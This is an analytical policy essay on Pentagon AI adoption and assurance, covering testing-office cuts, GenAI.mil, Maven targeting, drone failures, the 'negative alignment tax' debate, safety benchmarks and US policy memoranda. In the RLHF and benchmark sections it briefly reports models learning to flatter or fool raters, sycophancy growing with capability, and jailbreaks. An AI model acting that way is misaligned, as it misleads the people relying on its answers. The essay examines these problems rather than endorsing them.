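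The office later recovered some of the positions. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) counts 45 in January 2026, with the fastest recovery in space and cyber testing. The land warfare team fell from 19 positions to 4, then rose to 5. The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after staying between 237 and 266 since 2021. Some of the programmes removed had finished testing or been cancelled, so the drop overstates the loss of scrutiny.

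Hegseth's reorganisation matters particularly for AI because it eliminated the directorate for policy and emerging technologies, which probably did much of the office's work on how to test AI. It also matters that the office watches very little of the Pentagon's fast-track purchasing. In February 2026 its list covered 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on a route designed to field new equipment quickly, and its staff told GAO they feared that the services could use this route to avoid tests. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) says the testing office also lost the senior civilians who had put it "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes.

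GAO concluded that weapons are now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not confirm any case of this. The cuts were meant to get weapons into service sooner, but GAO did not show that they had done so for any weapon. Congress had ordered the Pentagon to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation affected testing, and by May 2026 the test office had missed that deadline.

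*The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (Guertin, Schmidt and Robert, 2026) describes a wider problem with the pace at which new capabilities now arrive. Nickolas Guertin and Douglas Schmidt both ran the test office before the cuts. Restoring all 126 positions would not by itself adapt a test method designed for aircraft to software that changes every month.

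### Office tools

Adoption has run furthest ahead of assurance in office software. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's website for commercial AI models, opened in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. It is intended for more than three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. The site had 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million daily users by mid-June (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). It had nearly 1.7 million users at the start of July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*) and more than two million in a single week by late September (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

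These counts come from Pentagon officials and mix daily, weekly and possibly cumulative figures, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. They also include people who logged in only once. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) comes closer to measuring sustained use. Half a million is about one in six of the intended users, which is still very fast adoption for a nine-month-old government computer system.

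People had reasons to try it that were unrelated to the Pathway. Many had presumably used chatbots at home, and a department that ranks its AI projects by usage gives managers a reason to encourage it. Mistakes are also easy to fix in work such as report writing, where a clerk can delete a bad paragraph. Fortune (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, credited AI with sharply cutting the time needed to write the reports that Congress requires, of which there were about 1,400 in 2020. In the earlier model, if the loss from a failure is no bigger than the gain from a success, the official should accept any failure rate below 50%, so a tool that is wrong a quarter of the time is well within the limit.

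In August 2026, Kane and Chaudhry warned that frontier models invent answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The figures come from a benchmark published in April 2025, so they describe models older than the ones now on GenAI.mil. But even if the true rate is much lower, the harm from invented answers stays small only while somebody checks the output. A wrong quantity in a logistics plan could do much more harm than a clumsy paragraph.

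The Pentagon did make some models wait. Hegseth said in January that xAI's Grok would be on GenAI.mil that month, and OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced ChatGPT on 9 February. Both arrived on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). ChatGPT took 203 days from its announcement, while the department's target was 30 days. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) attributes the approval to months of security testing, and both products had to qualify to handle sensitive unclassified data. Contract negotiations may explain part of the delay. A dispute over terms of use kept out Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon had also planned to offer.

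The Pentagon waits for assurance that a model will not leak its data, but that check does not measure how often the model is wrong. Faster security reviews would have given users access to ChatGPT sooner, which supports a narrow version of claim 2. Research to make ChatGPT's answers more reliable would not have shortened the months-long wait.

### Decision support

A mistake does far more harm when software helps choose what to bomb. Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to find objects in drone video. Its current form, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines intelligence to help commands plan and carry out strikes. Kane and Chaudhry report that in the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The tempo was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion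 of Iraq. American forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

If careful checking took an hour for each target, 1,000 targets would have kept 125 analysts busy for an eight-hour shift. The military has that many analysts, but safety depends more on whether it assigned enough of them to this task than on the number of targets. A commander who receives targets faster than people can check them must either leave some unused or rely on the software.

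Doubts about Maven clearly did not stop the military from using it in this war. That could be consistent with claim 1 if commanders had resolved their doubts first, and the project's nine years gave them time to learn what its image recognition could do. But Claude was a much newer part of the system, and seeing Maven find trucks in photographs would not have taught commanders how well a language model ranks targets.

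One American strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

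The deaths are confirmed, but AI's role in them has not been established. The explanations in the press would also need different remedies. If an old database still listed the building as a military site, a model could have reproduced the data perfectly and the missile would still have hit a school. A more reliable model would not have helped, though up-to-date data might have. If officers relied on the software too much, a better test record might have made matters worse. Neither explanation fits the view that too little trust is the main problem.

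There is no public sign that the strike made the Pentagon use less AI. On 1 May it raised the number of AI suppliers approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate models, according to Kane and Chaudhry. In late June it launched Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents for battle management and targeting (Edwards 2026, *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*). Individual officers may have become more careful with Maven's recommendations, which purchases and launches would not show. But the Pentagon as a whole did not respond with the refusal that the 2021 commission predicted, even though officials themselves partly blamed the disaster on AI.

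### Weapons

Failures of autonomous boats and drones have had more visible consequences. Reuters reported in August 2025 that a drone boat had stalled during a Navy test off California the month before, and that another had hit it and vaulted over its deck. In an earlier test, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support vessel, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures and human error. Afterwards the Pentagon's innovation unit paused a contract with L3Harris, one of the companies that supplied control software.

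A trial in Alaska that summer went badly too. C4ISRNET reported that one American drone repeatedly failed to find its target when testers jammed its signals and finally crashed into a hill, and that another flew past its target and burst into flames. These drones might have done well without interference, but they lacked what the White House calls robustness under the conditions that any serious enemy would create.

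The clearest case of users rejecting a weapon comes from Ukraine. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that soldiers of Ukraine's security service had stopped using Altius attack drones, made by the American company Anduril, in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets. Anduril describes failures in testing as a normal part of development, which is fair, but the Ukrainian soldiers were using the drones in a war. They gave them up even though they badly needed weapons, as the second half of claim 1 predicts.

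The adoption argument assumes that unreliability causes distrust, which requires people to see the failures. Failures are easiest to see in weapons. An operator can see a drone fly into a hill, while a poor target recommendation looks much like a good one until someone investigates the strike, and perhaps even then.

The Pentagon also makes small drones compete before it buys large numbers of them. In September 2026 it announced the winners of the second "Gauntlet", a contest in its Drone Dominance programme, and it now plans to buy about 60,000 drones from them (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*). Performance in the trial leads quickly and directly to orders, much as proponents of the adoption argument want. But a contest only ranks the entrants, and the best of a weak field can still be unreliable. Many small attack drones also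 depend on a human pilot, so success in the contest is little evidence of how well a drone would choose targets on its own.

### The July demonstrations

Kane and Chaudhry's strongest evidence that the Pentagon's rush has not produced usable systems is a missed deadline. The January memorandum named seven "pace-setting projects" and required each to give a first demonstration, with its intended users, within six months, by 9 July. In August, they wrote that the department had missed the deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status.

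That account seems too sweeping. GenAI.mil, one of the seven, had more than a million users by then. A second, Swarm Forge, tests ways of fighting with groups of drones. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in January that one operator at a demonstration at Camp Blanding, Florida, commanded three types of armed drone that struck targets almost simultaneously. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) describes the line-up for a further event, and Lockheed Martin says it showed its swarming software at Swarm Forge's "Crucible" in June. The Pentagon also publicly launched Agent Network that month, though the launch does not show that the system has been demonstrated.

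The other four are a simulation project called Ender's Foundry, two intelligence projects, and Enterprise Agents, which automates office work. It is not publicly known whether they met the deadline. Even if they clearly missed it, the cause could be late contracts rather than doubt about reliability.

Kane and Chaudhry also predicted that without more capacity to evaluate and support AI, its use would stay confined to a handful of early-adopter offices. With two million users in a week, office tools have already spread further than that. The prediction may still hold for systems that commanders would use in combat, where a working demonstration is far from a unit training with the system and taking it to war. Their warning that operators bypass tools they distrust also fits combat systems, and the Ukrainians' treatment of the Altius illustrates it better than anything known about GenAI.mil.

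### A British comparison

Britain's Ministry of Defence added assurance to its procedures at about the time Sullivan was speaking. Its directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), published in November 2024, requires teams to consider safety, security and ethical risk from the first plans for an AI system through to its use. Each major part of the ministry must also appoint a senior officer responsible for this. The ministry presents its approach as a way of enabling adoption, the same argument the Pentagon made in 2022.

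The main difference is that British project teams must show that they have dealt with the risks, whereas Hegseth's board invites American officials to ask for requirements to be lifted. A study could test which arrangement gets dependable systems to troops sooner by following similar systems through both processes and recording how long approval takes and how many are still in use a year later. Comparing the total number of systems each country fields would not settle the question, because the American forces are much larger and spend far more on AI.

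## Whether safety research makes AI more competitive

Approval rules like Britain's add work to a project, even where they save time later. AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research, argues that such research can produce a better model, so even a developer who cared only about beating rivals would fund it. The alignment tax would then be negative, and developers would not have to choose between safety and speed.

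The company set out the idea in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), calling it "fairly speculative and optimistic". It was more confident by early 2025, when it rewrote the case for Washington in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, which compares alignment to the F-16 fighter. The F-16's designers insisted on a light, agile aircraft when military leaders wanted heavily armed ones, and air forces around the world later bought it because it fought well. But the designers wanted a light aircraft because they thought it would win fights. Their success shows that an unpopular design can win, but it doesn't show that a safety measure improves performance.

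By November 2026 AE Studio was arguing that as models keep learning and improving after deployment, they will lose any alignment that doesn't also make them more capable. On that view, a negative tax is necessary for alignment to last, rather than a bonus.

### Training on human feedback

AE Studio's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a three-step method developers use to turn a model that only continues text into a helpful assistant.

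1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices.
2. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula for the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). With equal scores the chance is 50%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%.
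3. They adjust the first model so that its answers score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

If the raters in this procedure prefer answers that are both helpful and harmless, the model learns both at once. AE Studio is right that researchers developed RLHF partly as an alignment technique, and that companies with little interest in alignment adopted it because their products needed it. It quotes a 2022 paper in which Anthropic reported that its alignment training improved the capabilities of large models. In the same passage, however, Anthropic reported that the training made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) less capable. If that still holds, it matters to armed forces, because a model that has to run on a drone or a radio will often be that small.

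RLHF also left serious problems. The reward model learns what raters like, and raters may like flattery, or an answer that looks right but that they cannot check. A model can then score well by pleasing or fooling them. RLHF is AE Studio's best example of alignment work that makes AI more competitive, yet AE Studio now says that RLHF and similar methods shape how a model behaves but "don't align the model underneath", and that people break through the safeguards of new models within hours of release.

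A reader who replied to *The case for a negative alignment tax* suggested looking at the parts of RLHF separately. The reader argued that capability would probably improve if developers told raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harmlessness, since users already complain about refusals. AE Studio answered that RLHF accounts for much of the difference between GPT-4 and its raw version, which goes far beyond refusals. Both points can be true, because helpfulness training may improve capability by more than harmlessness training reduces it.

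Another reader distinguished between different things people call the alignment tax. Alignment research might make AI products better on average, yet a safe version of some future, very powerful AI could still be harder to build than a dangerous one. That extra difficulty is the kind of tax that matters most for catastrophic risk, and we can learn little about it from better chatbots.

Alignment work also competes with other uses of a developer's money. Suppose $1 million of alignment work raises a product's revenue by 3%, while the same sum spent on capability research raises it by 5%. The alignment work is better than nothing, but a company that chooses it gives up two percentage points of revenue growth. AE Studio replies that some alignment techniques may be the cheapest way to improve certain capabilities. That may be so, but a company that knew of such a technique would already have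 a commercial reason to use it.

### Whether human feedback sped up AI

If RLHF made products better, it may also have made AI advance faster. Paul Christiano, who worked on the technique at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that others would have developed RLHF eventually, and that it was not yet very important to AI companies' revenue because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. In return, he argued, researchers gained a basic method whose failures they could study in real systems.

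A critic replied that ChatGPT, then two months old, owed most of its success to RLHF and had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano gave more credit to how easy the product was to access and to the public's ignorance of how good the models had already become. They came closer to agreeing when the critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano accepted that $10 billion would then be an increase of 2 to 5%, and estimated that this might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. The critic thought this money would speed up advanced AI perhaps three to five times as much as the same amount of other AI investment, though all these figures are guesses.

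The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was apparently trained without RLHF and which the critic considered too poor to be commercially viable. That would suggest that imitation was a bad substitute for RLHF, but an outsider had only guessed at how Microsoft trained the chatbot.

AE Studio's argument depends on the critic being largely right. If companies could not have sold chatbots without RLHF, the technique is a good example of a negative tax, but it also hastened the technology whose dangers it was meant to reduce. If Christiano is right, the acceleration was small, and so was the commercial advantage. An official who wants AI fielded sooner can welcome both, but someone who worries about catastrophe has to ask whether the gain in safety was worth the lost time, and neither side had a way to measure that.

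### What the ten papers measured

The 2025 essay lists ten papers as evidence that safety measures also improve performance. According to AE Studio's summaries, four of them report gains only in mathematics, common sense or planning. In one of these, *Step-KTO*, researchers told a model whether each step of its reasoning was correct, which raised its scores on hard mathematics tests. This feedback could make a model more dependable, and reasoning in checkable steps might help people supervise it. But the gain AE Studio reports is in capability, and a company with no interest in safety would have had good reason to do the same research.

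Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, offer much better evidence, because they measured both. They trained a small model to rewrite other models' answers, using examples of original answers and corrected ones. The small model reads the user's question and the first answer, then writes an improved version. Tested with 11 models on two sets of safety questions, the version with 7 billion parameters improved helpfulness by an average of 21.9% and harmlessness by 23.8%. (The 68.9% gain in helpfulness that the paper's summary advertises comes from tests of ordinary dialogue.)

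But the gains were uneven. On a test of reasoning about dialogue, the eight open models improved by 49.5 to 98.8%, while GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 improved by only 6 to 10%. The largest version of Llama 2, which had already had safety training, became slightly less harmful on one question set but 6.6% less helpful. A frontier developer would therefore have gained less than the average. The method also takes extra computing time because a second model must process every answer.

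Two of the remaining five papers point to a positive tax. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* assumes in its title that the tax exists. According to AE Studio, the paper's researchers averaged a model's parameters from before and after RLHF, which kept most of the alignment while losing little of what the model already knew. Although that loss is small, it still counts as a positive tax.

In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed a model's behaviour by adding carefully chosen numbers to its internal activity while it ran. They steered two small models more precisely than earlier methods could. AE Studio counts this as a gain in capability, since the model follows instructions more exactly. But the researchers found that stronger steering reduced a model's general capabilities with every method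 they tested.

### Safety scores and general ability

In its 2024 essay, AE Studio acknowledged the danger of "safetywashing", which means passing off gains in capability as gains in safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues had just tested how easily that could happen with benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to report progress.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They then used a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% means the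 two rankings are in the same order, and −100% means they are in reverse order.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
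| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists tricks meant to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user favours | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so TruthfulQA and ETHICS behaved much like capability tests. More capable models scored worse on the weapons benchmark almost by definition, because knowing more about weapons lowers a model's score. The sycophancy result is more interesting because more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

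A high correlation between safety and capability scores doesn't show that safety research makes models more capable, because the correlation probably arises from bigger models trained on more data doing better on both kinds of test. If so, companies will improve those safety scores as part of their normal business, and the safety properties with low or negative correlations will need deliberate work.

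The models in that study are now old, and its exact figures may no longer hold. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. They also confirmed one of the earlier suspicions about BBQ, a test meant to measure bias. Accuracy on BBQ tracked reasoning tests more closely than it tracked other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result companies publish with a new model.

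Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied agents, which matter more for military planning than chatbots do. Three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Models with higher knowledge scores completed more tasks in a simulated retail setting, but after the researchers controlled for knowledge, none of the safety scores had a detectable link with task completion. A link might have appeared if safer agents were generally more useful. But with so few models, the study could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.62 or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

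Small samples can also mislead. Wang and colleagues saw a strong apparent trade-off between two kinds of safety when they had seven models, but it vanished when they had 18. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) collects preliminary evidence that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more, and the vanished trade-off is a reason to treat that evidence with caution. Deliberate safety work does seem to help, however. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, reports that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced vulnerability substantially more than greater general capability would predict.

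### What safety measures cost

AE Studio has since measured the drawbacks of one of its own methods, GRAM, which it developed with Anthropic. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which gives a model separate groups of neurons for dangerous subjects such as virology. When the model trains on virology text, most of the learning goes into the virology group. Developers can later delete that group or leave it in place for a trusted laboratory.

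Deleting a group removed the knowledge about as well as never training on the subject. Performance on general text stayed close to that of an ordinary model, at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM also produced five versions of a model from one training run, using a fifth of the computing needed to train five separate models on filtered data. But that saving is relative to another safety measure. Compared with an ordinary model that has no such protection, GRAM does not improve general performance, so its tax is close to zero rather than negative.

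Even that result is provisional. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* notes that the researchers measured how well the models predicted text but did not test them on real tasks or at frontier scale. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its products. AE Studio has a commercial interest in GRAM, since the Pentagon AI office's online marketplace lists it as eligible for contracts.

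Most current safeguards leave dangerous knowledge in the model. Companies train models to refuse certain requests and use classifiers, separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. Anthropic writes that it is difficult to make these safeguards robust without degrading performance on harmless requests. A set of classifiers it tested in early 2025 increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. A chatbot company might tolerate that, but the extra computing could matter more on a ship or in a vehicle with limited hardware. Adding safety instructions to an agent's prompt requires almost no extra computing, but *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports that such measures reduced unsafe behaviour by only 5 to 10%.

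The financial cost is harder to estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 blog essay, estimates that the tests for dangerous abilities in recent American bills would cost a large developer about $25 million a year. That is 0.1% of the cost of training a future model, which is a guess of at least $25 billion. The essay reports that people at AI companies considered 1% more realistic, mostly because of staff, complexity and delay. Later laws might add another 1%. If the United States has ten times China's computing power, a 2% cost would reduce the lead to about 9.8 times.

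The conclusion is plausible, but it depends heavily on the guess about training costs. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the same tests would come to 2.5%. The estimate covers only the tests and disclosures that legislators were considering, not the research needed to solve alignment. That research could cost far more, and nobody knows how much would be enough.

### Which safety work needs outside money

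Customers notice when a model follows instructions, does arithmetic correctly and stops inventing facts, so companies have good reason to pay for that work themselves. Government money would mostly replace theirs. The exceptions are needs that few civilian customers share, such as the need for a small model that keeps working on a drone while an enemy jams it.

Companies have less reason to pay for safety when the harm falls on someone else. If a stranger uses a model to help make a pathogen, the developer bears only a fraction of the damage. Companies may also have less reason to reduce flattery, because users, possibly including commanders, may prefer a model that agrees with them. When a safeguard already exists and costs little, as with tests for dangerous abilities, requiring it of every developer prevents any of them from gaining an advantage by skipping it. A rule can't require a safeguard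 that nobody yet knows how to build, such as a way to detect a model that hides its aims, so research needs funding first.

AE Studio asks for government grants, computing credits and preferential contracts for companies that use the best alignment methods. It also proposes that data centres on federal land reserve some of their computing for "capability-friendly alignment R&D". These measures would direct public money to the projects that companies are most likely to fund anyway. AE Studio also calls for backing neglected ideas, most of which it expects to fail. That is a better use of public money, because a single firm has little reason to pay for a long shot whose results would also help its rivals.

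Any such fund would attract relabelled capability research, which Ren and colleagues list among the causes of safetywashing. They recommend that anyone proposing a new safety test report how closely it tracks general capability. A funder could also require applicants to show an improvement on a fixed model, so that they could not get the improvement by switching to a bigger one.

The choice of score matters too. R-Judge, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues examined, tests how well a model identifies unsafe records of agents' behaviour, which make up 52.7% of the total. Its main score combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. A program that always answered "unsafe" would catch every unsafe record and be right 52.7% of the time, for a score of 0.69 out of 1. That beats five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell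 some safe records from unsafe ones.

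## What governments have required, promised and funded

A government can act on the adoption argument by making very different commitments. It can require the truck-spotting program to pass realistic trials before anyone fields it. It can fund research, for example by paying a university to study why such programs mistake tractors for trucks, without delaying any program until the study is finished. Or it can state that its forces value dependable AI, without assigning an office or money to act on the statement.

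Only a condition on deployment can keep a bad system out of service. Research may do more good in the long run, but a research grant never delays a deployment, so an official can support research while believing that assurance slows everything down. A government that funds research but sets no conditions therefore hasn't shown that it believes claim 2, that assurance saves more time than it takes.

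### Conditions under Biden

Biden's White House put most of the conditions that came with NSM-25 in a companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (October 2024). The framework barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, to infer a person's religion or ethnicity from biometric data alone, or to take humans out of actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. These bans applied however well a system performed in tests, so the adoption argument cannot explain them.

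One restriction did depend on evidence. An agency could not use AI to estimate the civilian casualties of an attack unless trained staff oversaw the estimates and the agency had rigorously tested the system for that purpose.

The framework also set minimum practices for "high-impact" uses, where an AI's output would be the main basis for a decision with serious consequences, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. Before using such a system, an agency had to assess its risks and benefits, test it in a realistic setting and get a review from someone who had not built it. It also had to train operators, guard against automation bias and monitor the system during use.

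An agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice for up to a year, for example if following it would seriously impede critical operations. Whoever drafted that exception evidently expected assurance to slow some urgent work, despite what Sullivan told the officers that day. Agencies had 180 days to start following the practices, so the deadline fell in April 2025, three months after Biden left office. It is not publicly known how faithfully they complied.

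Biden also assigned the AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, to test frontier models before release. The tests could inform an agency's decision, but a company could decline them and still sell its model to the Pentagon.

### Research under the AI Action Plan

Trump's White House put more emphasis on research. Its *AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, contains the clearest official version of the adoption argument since Sullivan's speech. The plan notes that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model's behaviour hard to predict. It argues that this can make advanced AI difficult to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake, and that breakthroughs in understanding AI would let the country use it more fully.

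The plan called on DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, and control is the study of how to keep a model within limits even if its aims are wrong. DARPA's partners would be the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the new name for the AI Safety Institute. The White House also wanted to prioritise these subjects in its next national plan for AI research.

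None of this stops the Pentagon from fielding systems that nobody can explain while the research goes on. Six months later, Hegseth ordered it to get new models into use within 30 days. The plan promised support and named offices but included no budget, so DARPA would have to use existing funds or ask Congress for more.

### How an advocate builds the request

In *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo apparently written in 2025, a fellow in the Federation of American Scientists' AI safety policy programme bases requests to government on the adoption argument.

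According to the memo, AI companies think it could take 5 to 10 years to reliably understand what happens inside models, while some forecasters expect AI to match humans at most tasks as early as 2027. If both are right, officials would have to either deploy powerful systems that nobody understands or hold back and fall behind.

The fellow then warns of lost adoption, relying on the 2021 commission's sentence about leaders, operators, Congress and the public. But the condition for this warning gets weaker with each restatement. The commissioners wrote about systems that routinely fail or are unpredictable in seriously harmful ways. The memo's introduction requires only that people perceive a system as unreliable, and a later passage requires only that systems are "not always reliable and secure". No complex software is always reliable, so the last version would apply to almost everything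 an agency buys. The memo gives no example of a system that an agency kept out of service because it was opaque.

Interpretability could help developers correct a model's outdated facts, remove secrets it has memorised, and block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its safeguards. The fellow acknowledges that current methods of editing or removing knowledge can make a model perform worse. In AE Studio's terms, these methods still have a positive alignment tax, which the research is supposed to reduce.

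The fellow wants a White House council to name interpretability a strategic priority in the national research plan. The budget office could then tell agencies to follow that plan, DARPA and the National Science Foundation would include interpretability in their budget requests, and Congress would decide whether to fund it. The money could go out as grants, prizes or tax credits. The fellow also wants agencies to sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups, which would attack models meant for high-stakes work and study the weaknesses they found.

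Finally, the memo asks agencies to prefer interpretable systems when they buy, by treating ignorance of how a system works as a cost. Suppose an opaque system costs $10 million and an interpretable one $11 million. If the agency adds $2 million to the opaque bid for the extra risk, the interpretable system wins. If the opaque system costs only $8 million, it wins despite the penalty. This preference would change some purchases but, unlike a condition, would not rule any system out. It also requires a ranking of systems by how well people understand them, which the fellow admits is currently hard to define.

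The procurement preference is still the request that best tests the adoption argument, because if opacity kept agencies from using AI, they should already be willing to pay more for systems they can understand.

### Adoption and assurance in NSPM-11

When Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, he cancelled NSM-25 and its associated guidance, including the framework's minimum practices. He made assurance one of four pillars of the new policy, alongside adoption, adaptation (fitting commercial AI to government work) and accountability. Under the assurance pillar, agencies must ensure that all AI they adopt is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. They must also test its performance and security, and prevent vendors from switching it off without approval.

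The table lists the provisions most relevant to assurance. The White House set deadlines of 90 days (3 September) or 120 days (3 October).

| Provision | Due | What it asks for | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance pillar | No date | AI designed to have the four properties, and tested | Condition without a threshold |
| Research priority, section 5(d) | No date | Research on the four properties | Support, if money is available |
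| Autonomous weapons directive | 3 September | A revised text | Change to an existing condition |
| Policy on AI in national security systems | 3 September | Rules for governing its use | Possible new conditions |
| Computing roadmap | 3 September | A plan that should include an AI test range | Support, if money is available |
| Risk and assurance strategy | 3 October | Baseline security practices | Possible new conditions |
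| Testing methods | 3 October | Standard ways to test and evaluate AI | Support for testers |

In section 5(d), Trump tells agencies to prioritise research on the four properties, but he does not name a lead agency or an amount of funding. The section's heading, "Building Capacity for AI Adoption", is about the closest he comes in the memorandum to arguing that assurance leads to adoption. The test range also depends on money from Congress, and the September deadline applied only to the plan for the range.

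Standard testing methods could matter more than either, as a first step towards the shared standard of evidence that Courtney proposed. The September policy on national security systems could also bring back many of the conditions Trump had just cancelled, if it closely follows the rules for civilian agencies. He asked for it to match those rules as far as appropriate, and they require testing and an impact assessment before an agency uses high-impact AI.

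In his part of the assessment of the memorandum he wrote with Horowitz, Nguyen starts from the government's dependence on AI that it did not build and could not replicate. Under Biden, frontier models went to a civilian standards body for voluntary tests. Nguyen reads Trump's memorandum as bringing testing inside the national security agencies and making assurance a term of the contract. That reading is generous, because the memorandum's assurance pillar mentions contract clauses only as a way to stop vendors from interfering with a system. The memorandum doesn't specify who decides whether a model is reliable enough, or require that a model that fails be kept out of use. Nguyen also warns that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, and wants Congress to fund independent evaluation and put the main provisions into law.

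Horowitz is more worried about whether officials will follow the text. He supports its emphasis on human accountability, which he finds consistent with Biden's memorandum, but thinks such a system works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances. He is right that the two presidents' principles are similar, but Biden also issued a list of conditions that agencies had to satisfy, while Trump left any equivalent to later documents. That difference gives some support to the title of a response by EPIC, a civil liberties group, *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

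### The September and October deadlines

The most closely watched deadline was for Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Under the 2023 version, senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before fielding, and the weapons must go through realistic testing. These requirements are the firmest in American policy on military AI, although the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive does not set specific testing protocols for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

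Horowitz thought an update made sense given how fast the technology was changing, but said its value would depend on its content. A week after Trump ordered the revision, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how he would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced the role of human judgement. Gallego was concerned that a revision drafted hurriedly in 90 days would save time by requiring less evidence, although faster testing is not always worse.

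The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, discussed what it should change. By early December, three months after the deadline, no new directive had been publicly reported. The Pentagon has probably missed the deadline, since it published the 2012 and 2023 versions, though officials may have finished a text without releasing it. The 2023 directive is presumably still in force.

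Work on fielding drones has continued. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo about a new headquarters for the military's scattered drone efforts. Its leaders intend to send the President their choice of commander by 7 January and to begin operating by October 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, they expect Hegseth to delegate whatever authority he already has.

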